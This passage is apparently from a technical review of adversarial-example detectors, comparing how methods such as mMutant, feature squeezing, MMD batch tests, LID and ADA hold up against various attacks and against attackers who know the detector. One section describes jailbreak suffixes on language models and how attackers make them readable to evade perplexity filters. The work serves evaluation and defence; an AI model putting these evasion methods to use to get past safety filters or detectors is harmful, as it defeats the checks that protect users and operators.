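mMutant, another detector in Eniser and colleagues' comparison, makes small permanent changes to copies of the network, 500 by default. Its score is the *label change rate*, the share of copies that disagree with the original network's answer. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly better than RAID against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Against PGD, however, its AUROC was only 0.12, while RAID scored 1.00.

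An AUROC of 0.12 is much worse than guessing, which means PGD's images were usually more stable than clean ones. PGD leaves the image deep inside the wrong class, where the classifier is often more than 99% confident. Reversing the rule to flag very stable images would raise the AUROC to 0.88, but the detector would then miss attacks that stop at the boundary. mMutant therefore measures how close an image is to a boundary, and only some attacks produce images near one.

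Feature squeezing disturbs the image instead, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of brightness levels. Its score is the largest difference between the original's class probabilities and those of any simplified copy:

max over copies j of Σᵢ |p(x)ᵢ − p(xⱼ)ᵢ|

If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the original but 0.2 and 0.8 on a smoothed copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The maximum score is 2.

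Reducing the number of brightness levels can erase small changes. With eight levels instead of 256, neighbouring levels are about 36 steps apart. If an attack raises a pixel from 100 to 108, the change disappears because both values round to 109. If it raises a pixel from 88 to 96, the original rounds to 73 and the altered value to 109, so squeezing magnifies the change from 8 steps to 36. Most 8-step changes disappear, and the rest are usually too scattered to fool the classifier. Clean images also lose detail, so the classifier labels some of them differently after squeezing, which causes false alarms.

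### Eight detectors under the same conditions

Aldahdooh and colleagues considered it unfair to directly compare the detection rates published in detectors' original papers, because those papers used different classifiers, datasets and attacks. They sorted the rates into five broad bands instead. LID falls into the top band, 90% to 100%, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, while feature squeezing falls into the 50% to 69% band on CIFAR-10. Because the test conditions differed, this gap doesn't prove that LID is the better detector. The bands also don't account for false alarms.

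Aldahdooh and colleagues then ran their own comparison of eight detectors, including LID, feature squeezing and MagNet, on the three datasets above and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The attacks included some that use the classifier's parameters and some that don't. They computed the detection rate only on successful attacks and published their testing code so that others could add new detectors. They also considered practical matters, such as training time and the delay a detector adds to each answer.

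The comparison uses the same classifiers and datasets for every detector, but ranking by detection rate without considering false alarms could rank a detector higher simply because it flags more images. The study is most useful for checking one detector across many attacks, and less useful for identifying the best detector.

### Testing a whole batch

A trace too faint to identify one altered image may show up in the average of many. If an attack raises some measurement by half a standard deviation, the change hardly stands out from normal variation in a single image. The standard deviation of an average over 50 clean images is smaller by a factor of √50, or about 7, so the same shift in the average is about 3.5 standard deviations.

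Batch tests compare a set of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. The usual measure is *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Grosse and colleagues used for this purpose. It relies on a *kernel*, a function k(a, b) that is high when two inputs are similar. If x and x′ are random clean images and y and y′ are random images from the stream that the detector monitors,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

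where E denotes an average. If both sets come from the same source, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. A positive value means that the sets differ.

Random variation can also make a batch look different, so the test needs a threshold. It mixes the two sets, splits them again at random many times, and computes the measure for each split. If the value for the original sets exceeds 95% of the values from the random splits, the test flags the batch. This limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches without any assumption about the attack.

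*USAD* adds two measures that target the spread of the features rather than their average position. The first, *variance discrepancy*, computes how dispersed each set is. With a Gaussian kernel, for which k(a, a) = 1, the dispersion is

V = 1 − (average similarity between different images in the set)

and the measure is the squared difference between the two values of V. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.8 and the incoming ones 0.6, V is 0.2 and 0.4, and the discrepancy is 0.04. Squaring makes the test sensitive to unusually tight clusters as well as unusually wide ones.

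The second measure applies the instability idea to batches. It adds random noise to each image several times, records how the features vary, and uses an MMD to compare these patterns between the two sets. USAD then combines both measures into one score that allows for any overlap between the two.

The main experiment used PGD with a budget of 4/255 against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and set the false alarm limit at 5% per batch. With batches of ten altered images, USAD flagged every batch in 1,000 trials. SAMMD, an earlier test based on MMD, flagged 29%, and MMD-DUAL, which combines several kernels, flagged 75%. With batches of 50, SAMMD flagged 83% and MMD-DUAL flagged 100%.

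These batches contained only adversarial images. The next table shows the share of 50-image batches that each test flagged when some of the images were clean.

| Altered images in a batch of 50 | SAMMD | MMD-DUAL | Variance discrepancy alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 34% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 27% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 7% | 78% | 35% |
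| 0 | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

When ten of the 50 images in a batch were altered, the two older tests flagged barely more batches than when every image was clean. Variance discrepancy did better alone than as part of USAD, because the noise-based measure added little at that level and diluted the stronger signal. The paper argues for combining the two measures because other attacks may affect them differently. Its results suggest that variance discrepancy is unusually well suited to classifier-only attacks, but it also weakened the most when the attacker took it into account.

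A 5% false alarm rate for batches isn't directly comparable to a 5% FPR for single images. A stream of 1,000 clean images makes 20 batches of 50, and on average one of them triggers an alarm. The batch test doesn't identify which images are suspicious, so a reviewer may have to inspect all 50, the same number that a single-image detector with a 5% FPR would flag on average from the same stream.

A batch test also cannot stop a lone attack, because one altered image among thousands of ordinary ones leaves the batch almost unchanged. Batch tests suit an operator who expects many attacks close together, perhaps from one account, and wants to know when to switch on stricter checks. They may also flag harmless changes, such as a new camera or a different mix of users, because they detect any difference from the reference set that affects their measures.

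### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that uses a classifier's internal features is tied to that classifier. The fortieth feature of one network has no counterpart in another, so an operator who upgrades the classifier can't simply connect the old detector to the new one. In GraphRectify, Vashagh and Razavi-Far try to keep the part of the detector that doesn't depend on particular features.

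Their detector takes features from four stages of the network and compresses each stage into a list of 128 numbers. It computes how similar the lists are, adjusts each list using the others in proportion to that similarity, and passes the result to a small network that outputs the score. The detector can therefore respond to unusual relationships between early and late stages, even if each stage looks normal by itself.

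When the classifier changes, Vashagh and Razavi-Far freeze the part that compares the stages. They train new compression layers and a correction for each stage:

v′ = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, u))

Here v is the list from the new network, u is the list from the old network for the same image, and R is a small trained network. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can shift each number by at most 0.1. Each check takes considerably more computation because the old network must also run on every image to supply u.

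GraphRectify's final scores all come from detector-aware attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, so they don't show how many classifier-only attacks it would catch. They also don't include an FPR. Comparing its variants still shows when it helps to reuse a detector on a new network. The transferred detector did better than one trained from scratch when at least 5% of the training data was available for the new network, but worse on average with only 1%.

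Connecting the old detector without retraining it gave an average AUROC of 0.30. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute this to the mismatch between the two networks' features. The mismatch probably contributed, but the attacks were also pushing the detector's score down, which could bring the AUROC below 0.5 by itself. A test with attacks that target only the classifier would separate the two causes.

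### Improbable text

The same reasoning applies to language models. Some attacks add a string of text, called a *suffix*, to the end of a request that the model would normally refuse. An automatic search looks for the suffix most likely to make the model comply. If the search optimizes only for compliance, the suffix can end up as an unreadable jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

A *perplexity filter* looks for text of this kind. It uses a language model to compute the probability pᵢ of each *token*, a word or part of a word, given the tokens before it. The perplexity of n tokens is

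exp( −(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ )

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The filter flags a request if the value is above a threshold.

A short suffix can go undetected in a long request if the detector measures only the perplexity of the whole request. Suppose a request has 180 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, followed by a 20-token suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1/5,000. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 5,000, but the whole request has a perplexity of only about 35. Checking short stretches of text separately solves this problem, but makes false alarms more likely on serial numbers, computer code and unusual names.

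The filter works only as long as the attacker doesn't account for how probable the text is. An attacker can add that probability to the objective, and the search will then favour suffixes that read like ordinary language. A manipulative request written by hand in plain English doesn't have unusual perplexity anyway.

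## How results change with the attack, its strength and the dataset

Two attackers who ignore the detector can get very different results against it, because one may make a smaller change to the image, push it further into the wrong class, or start from a different kind of image.

### A stronger attack that still ignores the detector

The original tests of several early detectors used simple attacks, such as FGSM and JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes as few pixels as possible). Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten methods from seven papers with their own L2 attack, computed on the unprotected classifier. They rebuilt seven of the ten methods themselves because the code had not been released. They also trained the supervised detectors on examples of the new attack, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the poor results.

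| What the detector examines | Simpler attacks | Carlini–Wagner attack, MNIST | Carlini–Wagner attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image, with a trained network (two versions) | Nearly 100% accuracy | 98.5% and 98% detected | 70% TPR at 40% FPR |
| Hidden activity, with a trained network (Metzen and colleagues) | 99% detected | – | 81% TPR at 28% FPR |
| Principal components of the image | – | Works | No detectable difference |
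| Principal components of hidden layers, first check only | 80% TPR at 0% FPR | 62% TPR at 37% FPR | 56% TPR at 40% FPR |
| A whole batch, by maximum mean discrepancy | – | Misses a batch of 100 | Misses a batch of 10,000 |
| Kernel density of hidden features | – | Works | Fails |
| Spread of the output under dropout | 96% TPR, FPR below 1% | 75% TPR, no FPR given | 95% TPR, no FPR given |
| Effect of blurring the image | Blurring undoes FGSM | Blurring undoes 80% of attacks | – |

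The tenth method restricts what the classifier receives instead of flagging anything, and Carlini and Wagner tested it only against an informed attacker.

Carlini and Wagner's copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of the simple attacks, which suggests that they had built it correctly. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images, for an accuracy of 76.5% on an equal mix of attacked and clean images. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from training rather than the attack, because they found this detector very hard to train and reported results for the best version they could produce.

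*Principal component analysis* (PCA) describes data along new directions, ordered from most to least variation in the data. One of the ten methods applies PCA to several hidden layers in turn and accepts an image only if it passes the check at every layer. This works well if each check raises almost no false alarms, as the designers found with an older attack on ImageNet. But false alarms add up across checks, so if five independent checks each flag 37% of clean images, only 0.63⁵, or about 10%, pass all five. With the stronger attack, the full series of checks flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

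The 2017 batch test did no better with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images than with a small batch. Later tests of the same family flagged most 50-image batches of PGD examples. They differ from the 2017 test in several ways, but the attack probably also affected the results, because PGD usually makes larger changes to the images.

Dropout gave the best result on CIFAR-10, at 95%. Without a false positive rate, we can't tell how that compares with the 96% it achieved against simple attacks on MNIST.

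### Empty borders in MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the method that applies PCA to the image itself. They noticed that adversarial examples have unusual weight on the last principal components, the directions in which clean images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and then looked for the cause.

Each MNIST digit is centred on a 28 × 28 grid, so the pixels near the edge are almost always 0. The last 74 of the 784 principal components mostly describe those pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the total variance in the training images. Typical attacks brighten some edge pixels slightly, which changes those components by far more than they normally vary.

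A much simpler rule would probably work as well. If an attack adds 0.01 to each edge pixel, a detector can flag any image whose edge pixels are not perfectly black, without PCA or any knowledge of the classifier. This rule would also flag an unattacked digit from a slightly dirty scanner. The PCA method therefore relied on a property of MNIST, not of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, where the photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

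An attacker could probably avoid the MNIST detector by not changing the edge pixels. Someone who only suspected that a detector existed might do this by luck, for example by changing only inked pixels.

Kernel density also worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner took each CIFAR-10 test image, found the closest adversarial example, and compared their densities. In 80% of cases the adversarial example had the higher density, so it looked more normal than the original. A rule that flags low densities is unlikely to work when attacks usually raise them, though the 80% figure is not itself a detection rate. Kernel density did work well on CIFAR-10 in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' tests on vision-language models, so it doesn't fail there for every classifier and attack.

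Carlini and Wagner advise against testing only on MNIST. Methods that had been tested only on MNIST were usually weaker on CIFAR-10, and some could not detect even FGSM. But dropout detected more attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so MNIST is not always the easier dataset.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

Metzen and colleagues tested how well a detector trained on one attack detects others. The table shows accuracy on ten ImageNet classes, measured on an even mix of clean and altered images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. "Iterative" is the basic iterative method, the forerunner of PGD.

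| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative, L∞ | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative, L∞ | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The test set had only 500 clean images and their altered copies, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance, but the larger gaps are clear. A detector trained on FGSM scored 61% on the L2 version of DeepFool, while one trained on that version scored 84% on FGSM. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

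The CIFAR-10 results only partly support this. As on ImageNet, detectors trained on the iterative attacks recognized FGSM, but detectors trained on FGSM did not recognize the iterative attacks. However, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks, the opposite of the ImageNet result. This may be because Metzen and colleagues attached the DeepFool detectors to a later layer than the others on CIFAR-10, but attached every detector at the same place on ImageNet.

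On both datasets, a detector trained on small changes generally recognized larger changes made by the same attack, but one trained on large changes did poorly on small ones.

The detector's threshold could account for part of this. Suppose a detector's scores for clean images average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Small changes raise the average to 1 and large changes raise it to 4. If training sets the threshold halfway between the two averages, the results are as follows:

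- After training on large changes, the threshold is 2. The detector catches 98% of large changes but only 16% of small ones, and its accuracy on small changes is 57%.
- After training on small changes, the threshold is 0.5. The detector catches 69% of small changes and nearly all large ones but flags 31% of clean images, so its accuracy on large changes is 85%.

Both detectors measure the same thing and have the same AUROC. An operator could make them identical by resetting one threshold. Metzen and colleagues report only accuracy, so readers can't tell from their figures whether a detector has a badly placed threshold or has learned the wrong pattern.

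### How hard to push

An attacker who suspects a detector can still choose κ, the margin by which the wrong class must win, or the size of the change. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how κ affects a detector that uses LID, the estimate of how fast an image's neighbours multiply with distance. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and trained a new detector for each κ, on examples of the same attack with the same κ. The defender therefore had the advantage of knowing exactly what was coming. The results for the Carlini–Wagner attack were:

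| κ | MNIST: AUROC | MNIST: detected | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 59% | 0.99 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 54% | 0.94 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.79 | 37% | 0.83 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.78 | 31% | 0.83 | 43% |
| 40 | 0.82 | 49% | 0.83 | 40% |

Lu and colleagues don't give the false positive rate at which they measured the detection rates, but the AUROC fell too. Testing only at κ = 0 would have made LID look excellent on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the attacker did best at κ = 30, and raising κ further made the attack easier to detect.

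A detector trained on a mixture of all five κ values caught fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 attacks at every κ, including κ = 0, where the specialized detector had caught 89%. Lu and colleagues found this surprising, since the mixture contained five times as many adversarial examples. Perhaps LID values change differently for confidently misclassified images than for barely misclassified ones, so no single rule fits both.

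Changing the attack had almost as large an effect as raising κ. The *elastic-net attack* adds a second penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective, on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which favours changing fewer pixels. With κ = 0, the LID detector caught only 43% of one version of this attack on CIFAR-10, even when it had been trained on that attack. Raising κ to 10 increased detection to 60%, although it had helped the Carlini–Wagner attack evade detection.

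Greater confidence can make an attack harder to detect. Suppose one of the classifier's features is near 0 for clean cats and near 10 for clean dogs, with the decision boundary at 5. An attack with κ = 0 leaves a cat just above 5, where clean images of either class are rare. A larger κ may move it to 9, among the dogs. Real networks don't always fit this picture. In the kernel density result, even the adversarial examples closest to the original CIFAR-10 images usually had higher densities than the originals. But the example also helps explain why a confident attack can defeat detectors that look for unstable predictions, as PGD did with mMutant. Blurring also becomes much less effective. Carlini and Wagner could make attacks survive blurring by raising the confidence, but the change to the image had to be three times as large.

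Larger pixel changes usually disturb other features too, which makes the attack easier to catch with a detector that measures those features. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with ADA, a detector that models the hidden activity of clean images in each class and flags images that fit the model badly. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 at a range of strengths, the joint evasion rate rose to a peak of about 13% at an intermediate strength and then fell.

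The joint evasion rate peaks at medium attack strength because stronger attacks fool the classifier more often, but ADA misses fewer of them. Suppose a weak attack fools the classifier on 20% of images and ADA misses 60% of those, a medium attack fools it on 70% and ADA misses 30%, and a strong attack fools it on 100% and ADA misses 5%. Multiplying each pair gives joint evasion rates of 12%, 21% and 5%.

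Miller and colleagues use the curve to argue that attackers should not simply make the classifier as confident as possible. They say that strategy suits only attacks on a detector that looks for low confidence, which they consider a weak design. They conclude that attackers need small changes to get past a good detector, even if no human ever looks at the images. Their argument is convincing for ADA, but not for LID, because more confidence reduced LID's detection over most of the range. Extra strength helps the attacker when the detector measures closeness to a decision boundary, because confidence hides the attack, but hurts when the detector measures departures from clean activity, which grow with the change.

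The 13% is the best an attacker who doesn't know the detector could do against ADA with a single attack strength, and guessing the strength will usually give a worse result. Reporting the whole curve shows both the peak and how much the attacker's result depends on choosing the right strength.

An attacker who has only a stand-in for the classifier has another reason to raise κ, because a barely successful attack often fails on the real model. Lu and colleagues computed attacks on one network and tested them on another that had a LID detector. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, their figures imply that the joint evasion rate rose from 0.6% at κ = 0 to 61% at κ = 40. On CIFAR-10 it rose only from 3.7% to 9.6%, mainly because even the most confident attacks rarely fooled the second network. Detection rates on CIFAR-10 were also low, between 1% and 18%, but most of the images that the detector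 accepted did not fool the second network.

### New attacks and new pictures for a vision-language model

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) varies the attack and the dataset separately. It presents SAEgis, a detector for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images. SAEgis uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild the model's internal values from a set of 32,768 features, of which at most 64 may be active at once.

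SAEgis compares clean and attacked images to find the 256 features whose activity rises most under attack. The model divides each new image into patches, and SAEgis calculates the average number of these features active per patch. It flags the image if this average exceeds a threshold set on clean images to give a 2% false positive rate. Averaging the counts from three layers usually works better than using one.

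The study uses three datasets: general images from a 2017 attack competition (NIPS17), general images from the training set of the LLaVA model, and medical images. It also uses three attacks, SSA-CWA and the newer M-Attack and FOA-Attack. In all three, the attacker computes the altered image on other models and relies on it also fooling Qwen, so this attacker knows less than one who has Qwen's parameters.

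When fitted and tested on the same attack and dataset, the three-layer version of SAEgis caught 97% of attacks on average. When tested on a new dataset, it still caught 96%, but its false positive rate was often far from the target. Each test set had 100 clean and 100 altered images, so the number of false alarms can be calculated from the published precision and recall. When SAEgis was fitted on medical images and FOA-Attack and then tested on NIPS17, it flagged 22 of the 100 clean images instead of the intended two.

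Simpler detectors did much worse. One compares the model's raw internal values with the averages for clean and attacked images. Its single-layer version, fitted on medical images and tested on LLaVA with FOA-Attack, flagged every image, including all 100 clean ones, so its perfect recall was meaningless. PIP, which trains a classifier on how the model distributes its attention when asked an irrelevant question, raised few false alarms in the same test but caught only 28% of attacks.

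The next table shows the share of attacks each detector caught when the attack was new but the dataset was the same. Each detector was fitted on SSA-CWA and tested on M-Attack.

| Detector | NIPS17 | LLaVA | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, layer that passes image information to the language model | 35% | 58% | 30% |
| SAEgis, first vision layer | 91% | 98% | 83% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 99% | 99% | 90% |
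| Raw internal values, three layers | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The first row shows the layer that SAEgis uses by default when it reads only one. When fitted on M-Attack, the detector caught 79% to 95% of M-Attack examples using that layer. The study finds that different attacks activate many of the same features in the first vision layer but fewer in later ones. It suggests that early layers respond to fine textures that the attacks share, while later layers respond to broader changes that vary by attack.

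Combining layers restored detection for the simpler detector too, so the sparse autoencoder's clearest advantage is on new datasets rather than new attacks. But more layers don't always help. On medical images, adding a middle vision layer to the first one reduced detection of M-Attack from 83% to 79%, and adding the default layer as well raised it to 90%.

If a new dataset shifts the counts for clean images, an operator can often reset the threshold using clean images from that dataset, without any examples of attacks. Resetting the threshold would not fix the worst failures on a new attack, because the counts for clean and attacked images overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

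The results for the two "new" attacks, FOA-Attack and M-Attack, are somewhat less independent than they appear. The study chose its three layers and the number of features after preliminary tests with FOA-Attack, and M-Attack activates almost the same features. The tests also change either the attack or the dataset but never both, although an operator may well face both changes at once.

### Scoring the worst of several attacks

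Average scores over several attacks can hide one attack that usually evades the detector. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, propose a stricter score. The tester groups attacks by norm and perturbation budget, runs every attack in a group on each clean image, and discards the results that don't fool the classifier. The image counts as detected only if the detector flags every remaining version; otherwise it is a false negative. The false positive rate is unaffected, because each clean image still receives one decision.

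The worst-case detection rate depends on whether the detector misses the same images under each attack. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the examples from each of three attacks that always succeed. If it misses the same images each time, the worst-case rate is also 90%. If the misses are independent, the rate is 0.9³, or 73%, and if they never coincide, it is 70%. Adding an attack that always succeeds can lower the rate but never raise it, so two detectors' rates are comparable only if both were tested against the same attacks.

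Granese and colleagues also vary the quantity that the attack maximizes. Besides cross-entropy, they use two measures of how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the original image. The fourth quantity, *Gini impurity*, is highest when the classifier is most uncertain. Maximizing it tends to leave images near the decision boundary, whereas maximizing cross-entropy pushes them across it.

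In an experiment on 600 artificial points in two classes, a detector trained on cross-entropy attacks was 71% accurate on those attacks but 62% on Gini attacks. One trained on Gini attacks fell from 87% to 63% when tested on cross-entropy attacks. The attacks also had different budgets, 1.2 for cross-entropy and 5 for Gini, so some of the loss may come from the size of the change. A detector trained on both attacks was 66% accurate on cross-entropy and 80% on Gini, worse on each than the detector trained on that attack alone.

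Granese and colleagues report that some of the leading detectors of the time had relatively poor worst-case scores on image datasets. Supervised detectors did about as well as unsupervised ones, so training on attacks gave them little advantage when they had to catch several at once.

The worst-case score describes an attacker who can submit every version of an image and needs only one to pass. It fits a system where a flagged attempt has no consequences, but it is too pessimistic where a single flag closes the attacker's account. It is still a useful limit there, because no strategy for choosing among the tested attacks could evade the detector on more images.

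A defender can respond by running several detectors, each good at a different attack, but then needs a way to combine their outputs. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, derive a rule that needs no further training. Each detector k gives a probability qₖ that the input is adversarial, and the combined probability is a weighted average:

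q = Σ wₖqₖ

For each input, the rule chooses new weights that bring the combined probability as close as possible to that of the detector that disagrees with it most. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Since each detector gives only one probability, the result depends only on the lowest and the highest. If nine detectors report 0.1 and one reports 0.9, an ordinary average gives 0.18, but this rule gives 0.5. One detector that recognizes an attack can therefore raise the score well above the average, even when the other nine miss it. One mistaken detector can raise the score of a clean image in the same way, so the threshold still has to control false alarms.

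The paper reports that its method performs better and more consistently than the leading single detectors on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when several attacks are used. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023), which derives its rule in a similar way, reports the same advantage even when the detectors it combines are simple ones that do worse individually.

The rule is optimal only if at least one detector works well against each attack. For a new attack, Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida prove that the error rate is at most the error rate on known attacks, plus a distance d between the images that the known and new attacks produce, plus a term for any disagreement about which images count as adversarial. The distance d runs from 0, when the two sets of images have the same distribution, to 2, when they don't overlap. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit is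 uninformative once d reaches 1.

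## What happens when the attacker learns about the detector

Some experiments on informed attackers measure how much more the attacker has to change an image to fool the classifier and also pass the detector. Others fix the size of the change and count how many attempts get past both the classifier and the detector.

### Fooling both models at once

The attacker needs an image x′ close to x that f misclassifies and for which D(x′) ≤ τ, where τ is the detector's threshold. A common method is to add a penalty for the detector to the Carlini–Wagner objective and minimize

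‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′) )

ℓ_D(x′) = max( D(x′) − τ, 0 )

The penalty ℓ_D falls to zero once the detector accepts the image.

An attacker who knows about the detector may need to change the input only slightly more to evade it. For example, the two-input classifier computes s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and answers B when s is negative. Suppose the attacker starts at (1, 0.5) and the detector flags every input with x₂ below −0.1. An unaware attacker goes to the nearest boundary point, (0.4, −0.3), at a distance of 1, and the detector flags it. An informed attacker can instead go to (0.133, −0.1), which is also on the boundary but is accepted by the detector. That point is at a distance of 1.054, about 5% farther.

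This detector blocks the shortest route but leaves others open. A stricter threshold would force the attacker to move farther, but only up to a point. Even if the detector flagged every input with x₂ below its starting value of 0.5, the attacker could leave x₂ alone and lower x₁ to −0.667, a distance of 1.67. An image has thousands of inputs instead of two, which usually gives the attacker many more routes.

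The search also needs a suitable c. With c = 0.4, which was enough against the classifier alone, the minimum is at (0.4, −0.1). The detector accepts that point, but the classifier still labels it A. With c = 0.8, the attack reaches the boundary at (0.208, −0.156), and the detector flags it. Any c above 1.11 leads to (0.133, −0.1). A tester who tried only 0.4 and 0.8 would wrongly conclude that the detector had stopped the attack.

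### The cost of evasion with full knowledge

For detectors that are themselves neural networks, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function, G, with an extra class for "adversarial". If the classifier has N classes and the detector's logit Z_D is positive when it flags an image, then

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each class i from 1 to N

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · (highest logit in Z(x))

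Suppose the highest class logit is 4. The extra class then has a logit of 6 when Z_D = 0.5, so G predicts it, and a logit of 2 when Z_D = −0.5, so G predicts a real class instead. The formula needs the highest class logit to be positive. The attacker runs the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on G, with one of the N real classes as the target, and every success fools the classifier and passes the detector.

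The table gives the average L2 change the attack needed with and without each defence. A dash means there is no separate success rate.

| Defence | Dataset | Attack success | Change without defence | Change with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 100% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 100% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
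| Separate network that examines hidden activity | CIFAR-10 | – | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | – | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Spread of the output under dropout | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Spread of the output under dropout | CIFAR-10 | – | About 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Blurring | MNIST | – | 2.05 | No increase |

Grosse and colleagues' scheme flagged 98.5% of unaware attacks on MNIST but none from an informed attacker, who had to change the images only 10% more. Blurring the images gave no extra protection because averaging neighbouring pixels works like one more layer of the network, and the attacker can compute gradients through it.

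The detector that examines hidden activity, a copy of the one by Metzen and colleagues, raised the necessary change by 34%, but from a small starting value. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the resulting change of 0.227 would be only about one brightness step out of 255 per colour value. Carlini and Wagner could not tell the altered images from the originals.

Kernel density and dropout forced the attacker to make larger changes to the image. To evade kernel density, the attack first fooled the classifier in the ordinary way, then altered the resulting image further until its density exceeded that of half the training images. On MNIST, people could begin to notice these changes, and the changes needed to evade dropout were nearly as noticeable. Carlini and Wagner describe dropout as requiring the largest change of any defence they tested, although their figure for kernel density on MNIST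 is slightly higher. Dropout was the more useful of the two because it also increased the size of the change needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, whereas kernel density had already failed there against the unaware attacker. The altered CIFAR-10 images still looked normal.

Two methods based on principal components also failed. One is a detector that looks for unusual weight on the last components, so it misses attacks that change only the first ones. The other gives the classifier only the first components. When a simple network received the first 25 components of MNIST images instead of all 784, attacks had to change the images nearly three times as much. But this gain came from comparing the method with an unusually weak classifier. Almost any ordinary convolutional network, the usual kind for images, was harder to attack without a defence than the simple network was with this one.

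### Detectors that held up better

The attack that Metzen and colleagues ran on their own detector raises a weighted sum of two losses:

(1 − σ) · J_cls + σ · J_det

Here J_cls is the classifier's loss on the correct label, J_det is the detector's loss on the answer "adversarial", and σ sets the balance between them. Each step uses only the signs of the two gradients. With σ = 0.3, a colour value moves by 0.25 brightness steps if the signs agree. If they disagree, it moves by 0.1 in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.

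The attack could change each CIFAR-10 colour value by at most one step out of 255. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and the detector was little better than chance at telling successful attacks from clean images.

They then trained a new detector against this attacker. During training, the attack altered each image with a probability of one half, using a random σ and the detector's current parameters, so the attacks changed as the detector improved. The new detector was more than 70% accurate at every σ they tried. Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of the detector on ordinary adversarial examples, so their success against it doesn't show that they would have beaten the improved version.

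ADA, which models the classifier's hidden activity on clean images, also remained partly effective against an attacker who knew about it. Miller and colleagues report that the paper introducing ADA adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to evade it on CIFAR-10. At its peak, the adapted attack fooled the classifier and evaded ADA on about 25% of images, compared with about 13% for an attacker who didn't know the detector. Nearly all of the images at that peak fooled the classifier, so ADA still flagged about three in four.

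The 25% probably understates what a fully informed attacker could do. It comes from using the single attack strength that worked best across all images, but this attacker can try several strengths on each image, run ADA privately on the results, and submit a version that passes. Unless the same images pass at every strength, this succeeds more often than using one strength for all of them.

Miller and colleagues argue that ADA at least makes the attacker do more computation. On their hardware, an ordinary Carlini–Wagner image took 0.72 seconds to compute, hundreds of times longer than ADA needed to check one, and evading ADA takes longer than that. But the attacker may need only one image, and at that speed one machine could make 120,000 a day. Even an attack that took 100 times as long would produce 1,200.

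### Practising on a substitute

A limited-knowledge attacker can test attacks only on a substitute detector. In the two-input example, suppose the substitute flags x₂ below −0.15, while the real detector flags x₂ below −0.1. An attack that only just passes the substitute ends at (0.2, −0.15), and the real detector flags it. If the attacker leaves a safety margin by keeping x₂ at 0, the attack ends at (0, 0) and passes both detectors. The distance is 1.118, 12% more than the unaware attack needed.

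Carlini and Wagner tested this on Grosse and colleagues' scheme by splitting the MNIST training images in half and training one protected network on each half. They gave the attacker full access to the first network, then tried the attacker's adversarial images on the second. They repeated the experiment with two unprotected networks to separate the detector's effect from the ordinary difficulty of transferring an attack.

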